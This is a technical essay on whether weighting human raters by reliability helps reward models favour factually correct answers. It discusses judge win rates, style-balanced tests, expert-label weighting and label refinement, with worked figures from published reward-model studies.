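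### What judged win rates miss

Suppose reliability weights reduce the share of an assistant's answers that contain factual errors from 20% to 10%. A judge compares the new assistant's answers with the old one's. If the judge notices an error in only one answer, it picks the other, and otherwise it picks at random. A judge that notices every error will prefer the new assistant 55% of the time. The figure falls to 52.5% if the judge notices half of the errors, and to 50.8% if it notices a sixth.

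Both of the lower detection rates are realistic for judges from 2024. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the altered Korean answers one at a time, each identified 9 of the 54 planted errors. When they saw the true version alongside the altered one, GPT-4o identified 26 and Claude 32, and they invented a reason for preferring one version in 13 and 16 cases respectively. Newer judges are probably better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports results on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs drawn from difficult tests. On its knowledge questions, GPT-4o scored 50.6%, about chance, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 67.5% at its highest setting.

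Win rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. RE-PO raised them by 3.4 points on average, but halving the error rate would raise them by only 2.5 points if the judge noticed half of all errors. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025), an earlier version of the RE-PO paper, describes the aim as estimating "the underlying consensus" of the raters, but that consensus may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement among raters comes from style or unclear tasks, so weights based on agreement may mainly change which style the reward model prefers. A judge could like the new style even if the answers were no more accurate.

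Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve this. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that when judges' verdicts are combined in the wrong way, more data can increase confidence in a wrong result.

### A test that could settle it

A developer could train several reward models from the same starting model and on the same preference pairs, changing one thing at a time:

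| Training run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | The baseline |
| Reliability weights | The total effect of weighting |
| The same weights, shuffled among the raters | The effect of discounting votes at all, whoever cast them |
| Equal weights, plus any gold labels used to set the weights | The value of those gold labels as ordinary training data |
| Equal weights, without the least reliable raters | The effect of filtering |

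The run with shuffled weights matters because any weight below 1 reduces a label's effect on the model, and that alone can help when the labels are bad. RE-PO, for example, improved win rates even on datasets that didn't identify the raters.

Each reward model would then choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one on questions with gold labels. The test also has to balance style between correct and incorrect answers, because crowdworkers in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues missed more errors when the tone was confident. Suppose one reward model always picks the more assertive answer, and another ignores style and picks the correct answer 75% of the time. If the correct answer is the more assertive one in 80% of the test pairs, the first model scores 80% and beats the second without assessing accuracy at all. If the correct answer is the more assertive one in half the pairs,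 the first model scores 50% and the second still scores 75%.

The test would also need to be large. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the pairs, the developer needs about 2,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in accuracy. With 54 pairs, the models would disagree on only about five. Even if the same model were right on all five, a split that one-sided would occur by chance one time in 16. Results also vary from one training run to the next, so the developer should train each version several times.

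MultiPref would be a good dataset for testing this because it identifies its raters, some of whom are subject experts. The RE-PO and RGPO experiments have already produced models trained on it with and without reweighting. Those models were trained with DPO and related methods, so they can score answers as a reward model would. Anyone who has them could run a correctness test without collecting new ratings.

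### Modelling what raters can judge

The most direct evidence that reweighting can help reward models favour accurate answers comes from a 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. It notes that reward models often give more weight to length or agreement with the user than to factual correctness, partly because raters lack the knowledge or time to judge. The paper adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is expected to match what they really value, whereas other proposals include asking raters only easy questions or giving them an AI assistant. In a setting where raters were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models assigned "higher value to important characteristics, like factuality" than existing methods did.

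The abstract gives the direction of this change but not its size. The size matters because a higher value for accuracy changes the model's choices only if it outweighs the value of style. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for accuracy and 2 points for a longer answer. Raising the value of accuracy to 1.5 would be an improvement, but the model would still prefer a long false answer to a short true one.

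The approach has an important advantage over RE-PO and RGPO, because it models what raters know instead of relying only on how often they agree with each other or with the reward model. A developer can expect lay raters to be poor judges of drug doses before seeing a single vote. One way to use that expectation is the scaled formula, $P(A\succ B)=\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with a small $\beta$ for questions that raters can't check. The table shows the lead that the correct answer would get if the reward model could fit each type of pair separately:

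| Type of pair | Raters who choose the correct answer | Lead with plain Bradley-Terry | Lead with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check ($\beta=1$) | 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Hard to check, raters nearly guessing ($\beta=0.1$) | 55% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Hard to check, raters misled ($\beta=0.1$) | 30% | −0.8 | −8.5 |

The adjustment works very well when raters are nearly guessing, because it correctly treats a 55% majority as a faint sign of a strong preference. But when a confident tone misleads most raters, it makes the false answer's lead ten times larger. The formula assumes that people who can barely judge a question will split almost evenly, so a 70% majority counts as overwhelming evidence.

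Multiplying the loss on misleading pairs by 0.2 instead wouldn't change the lead in this example, because the best fit to a set of votes is the same whether each vote counts fully or for a fifth. A smaller weight helps only when fitting those votes conflicts with fitting others, for instance because the network scores both types of pair using the same features. Setting the weight to zero is safer, since the reward model then relies only on what it learned from other pairs.

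FA-DPO, a version of DPO by Xu, Ye and colleagues, allows the probability of a reversed preference to depend on the pair. This is closer to how lay raters go wrong than a single error rate. If the estimated probability exceeded 50% on misleading pairs, the method could learn the correct preference from mostly wrong votes. The votes alone don't show which pairs those are, so the estimate would need gold labels or an assumption about what misleads people.

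### Robust training against systematic mistakes

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested several methods for handling noisy preferences on tasks with known answers. In one experiment, a language model with 2 billion parameters supervised one with 7 billion on school mathematics problems. The larger model first trained on worked solutions written by the smaller one, and then a version of the smaller model chose between pairs of the larger model's answers. The smaller model's mistakes were systematic, because they fell on the problems that were too hard for it.

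The researchers compared ordinary DPO with IPO, cDPO (DPO with label smoothing) and rDPO, which corrects for labels that someone has reversed at random. The table shows the share of problems that the larger model answered correctly. The last row is the paper's own method, iterative label refinement (ILR), which corrects the worked solutions instead of training on preferences:

| Method | After one round | After four rounds |
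|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| IPO | 36.0% | 34.6% |
| cDPO | 35.9% | 35.3% |
| rDPO | 35.7% | 33.9% |
| ILR | 36.5% | 37.9% |

After four rounds, cDPO was about a point better than DPO, and rDPO was slightly worse. All four preference methods lost accuracy between the first and fourth rounds. When the researchers replaced the small model's choices with correct ones, DPO did improve the larger model, so bad labels were a large part of the problem.

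Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a trade-off in DPO, which penalises the model for moving too far from the starting model. With unreliable feedback, the penalty has to be large, or the model learns the supervisor's mistakes. But a large penalty also prevents the model from unlearning the errors it already has. Reliability weights would face a similar trade-off if they worked mainly by weakening every vote.

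None of these variants estimates how reliable each rater is, so the experiment doesn't rule out that rater weights could help. With a single supervisor, though, there would be only one reliability to estimate. The results count mainly against methods that treat mistakes as random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports that, in simulated robot-control tasks, a leading noise-robust method learned significantly worse in some settings where labelling errors depended on particular features of the behaviour.

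### Better labels instead of better weights

The clearest improvements on correctness tests have come from changing the labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million after checking them. People verified a small share, using search engines and language models if they wished, though they had to use a search engine for any task that involved checking facts. Language models then labelled many more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had verified.

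An experiment within the project shows how much the checking process mattered. The same annotators worked on three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve the same initial reward model. These are its average scores across several benchmarks:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
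| A description of the task and instructions for judging that pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The 0.4-point gain may be chance, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The gain from the full procedure is much larger, and differences in rater reliability cannot explain it because the annotators were the same people throughout. Weighting these people by their reliability would have left out the most effective change, which was giving them the means to check the answers.

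The scores are averages over several skills, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from factual accuracy. In a related comparison, filtering the data with language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering it with human annotation raised it by 2.3.

The project also does the opposite of RE-PO when the reward model disagrees with a verified label. If the reward model gives a human-verified choice a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, the system looks for eight similar pairs to label next. Above 0.5, it looks for $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.9 leads to only one. A correct expert label that contradicts a common misconception therefore leads the system to seek more data on the subject, whereas RE-PO would reduce the label's influence.

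This safeguard doesn't apply to most of the data. In the later, fully automatic stage, the system keeps a pair without relabelling it whenever the best current reward model agrees with the recorded preference. If the reward model reproduces the raters' misconception, the wrong label stays.

### Current scores on correctness tests

RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, includes a factuality section in which the model has to pick the best of several answers. RM-Bench varies the style of the correct and incorrect answers, so it comes close to the balanced test described earlier, although it covers more than factual questions. These are scores published in 2025:

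| Reward model | Factuality (RewardBench 2) | RM-Bench, style favours the correct answer | RM-Bench, style favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 76.7% | 88.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 74.1% | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 58.2% | 90.3% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 79.8% | 91.9% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 97.0% | 86.5% |
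| The same, with reversed pairs added | 87.9% | 97.6% | 93.5% |

The first two rows show why style has to be balanced. Both older models score well when the correct answer is also the more attractive one, but only at about chance when style favours the wrong answer. On factuality, the best of these small reward models did better than Claude Opus 4, a much more general system, which scored 82.7% as a judge.

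A reward model's accuracy also depends heavily on what its starting model already knows. The three Skywork-Reward-V2 models trained without reversed pairs all used the same 26 million pairs, but their factuality scores range from 58% to 85%. Even the two with 8 billion parameters differ by 16 points when style favours the wrong answer. Researchers who compare a weighted reward model with an unweighted one built on a different starting model could easily mistake this effect for a benefit of weighting.

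The last row is the closest of these results to reliability weighting. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in pairs they had discarded, which has the same effect as giving those votes a negative weight. Factuality rose by 3 points, and accuracy against misleading style rose by 7. The same swap also raised average scores throughout an earlier version of the project.

Adding these pairs also increased the amount of training data, which could explain some of the gain but probably not all of it, since adding 12 million unfiltered pairs in the earlier version didn't improve the reward model at all. But the choice of which votes to reverse relied partly on human-verified labels, so the gain doesn't show that a developer could find those votes from rater agreement.

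Changing the training method helped less. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several reward models built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and every version with a modified loss function had a lower average score than the original. These modifications weren't reliability weights, and the researchers caution that the finding applies only to this group of models.

### Removing or rewriting bad data

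Filtering can help without any estimate of rater reliability. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset, with the choices of eight reward models. At most three of the eight models agreed with the human label on almost 26% of the pairs, and none agreed on 7%.

Some of those labels were plainly wrong. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the recorded preference was for an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a dog bed and toys. The researchers cleaned the dataset automatically, and an assistant trained on the cleaned data matched or beat one trained on the original data in 77% of comparisons. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so this is another gain in preference rather than in measured accuracy.

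The eight models that the paper calls "gold" reward models also learned from preference data and can share its mistakes, so their choices aren't gold labels. Yeh and colleagues also looked at pairs in which people thought both answers were bad, and traced 36% of these cases to misinformation or irrelevance in both. When both answers are false, weighting or reversing the vote can't teach the reward model what is true, so the pair needs a new answer.

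In the mathematics experiment, filtering by confidence had a larger effect than the noise-robust losses. After one round of DPO, the larger model's accuracy was 32% when it was trained on all of the small model's choices and 36% when it was trained on only the 15% that the small model was most confident about. The ordinary DPO results in the earlier table already include this filter, so the later decline happened despite the filtering.

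ILR instead uses the same unreliable choices to revise the training solutions. The developer splits the worked solutions into two halves and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new solutions for the half it hasn't seen, and the supervisor compares every new solution with the existing one. New solutions that the supervisor prefers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round. Finally, the developer trains a fresh model on the revised solutions.

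Starting afresh lets the model drop old errors without the penalty that limits DPO. The method still depends on the supervisor choosing the better solution more than half the time. Lay raters are right on only 30% of the misleading pairs in the earlier example, so when they compared a correct answer with an assertive false one from those pairs, they would replace the correct answer 70% of the time. Correcting the data therefore doesn't protect against a shared mistake if the people who make it also choose the corrections.

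Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people. Online workers had one or two minutes to write each answer and up to a minute to compare two answers, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. ILR again did better than DPO, but on a win rate judged by GPT-4o. The researchers note that the results looked most like their simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people found the answers fairly easy to compare, whereas lay raters checking specialist facts would find it harder.

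A screening test can favour a style of answer. One entry question in that study offered two answers about the area of a circle, both giving the correct figure of $25\pi$, and workers had to choose the one with the longer explanation to qualify. This is reasonable when the goal is helpfulness, but in a project measuring factual reliability it would score workers on their taste in explanations.

### Giving expert labels extra weight

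Weighting has a better chance of changing which answer a reward model prefers when the dataset contains some labels that are known to be better. Suppose lay raters have each cast one vote on 10,000 pairs. On the misleading 30%, they choose the correct answer 30% of the time. Experts then relabel a random fraction $f$ of all the pairs, and each expert label counts as much as $w$ lay votes. If the experts are always right, the correct answers receive more total weight on misleading pairs when

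$$wf+0.3(1-f)>0.7(1-f),\qquad\text{or}\qquad f>\frac{0.4}{w+0.4}$$

These are the numbers of expert labels needed to reach that point, including a version in which experts are wrong 13% of the time:

| Weight of an expert label | Experts always right | Experts right 87% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,857 | 3,509 |
| 5 | 741 | 976 |
| 10 | 385 | 513 |
| 50 | 79 | 107 |

If expert and lay labels have equal weight, experts would have to relabel over a quarter of the dataset before a reward model learned to score correct answers higher on misleading pairs. If each expert label counts ten times as much as a lay label, relabelling about 4% to 5% is enough. The extra weight does little harm on ordinary pairs, because experts and most lay raters already agree on them.

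Very high weights are less useful than they appear in the last row. Only about 24 of 79 randomly chosen expert labels would be on misleading pairs. A reward model might memorize those 24 answers without learning anything that applies to other questions, and each expert mistake would count as much as 50 lay votes. A few hundred labels at a moderate weight would be more sensible.

The developer has to set these weights using gold labels or knowledge of who the experts are. Weights based on agreement can instead favour lay raters over experts. In the earlier RE-PO example, an expert's correct label on a misleading pair had about a third of the weight of a lay rater's correct label. At that ratio, experts would have to relabel more than half the dataset.
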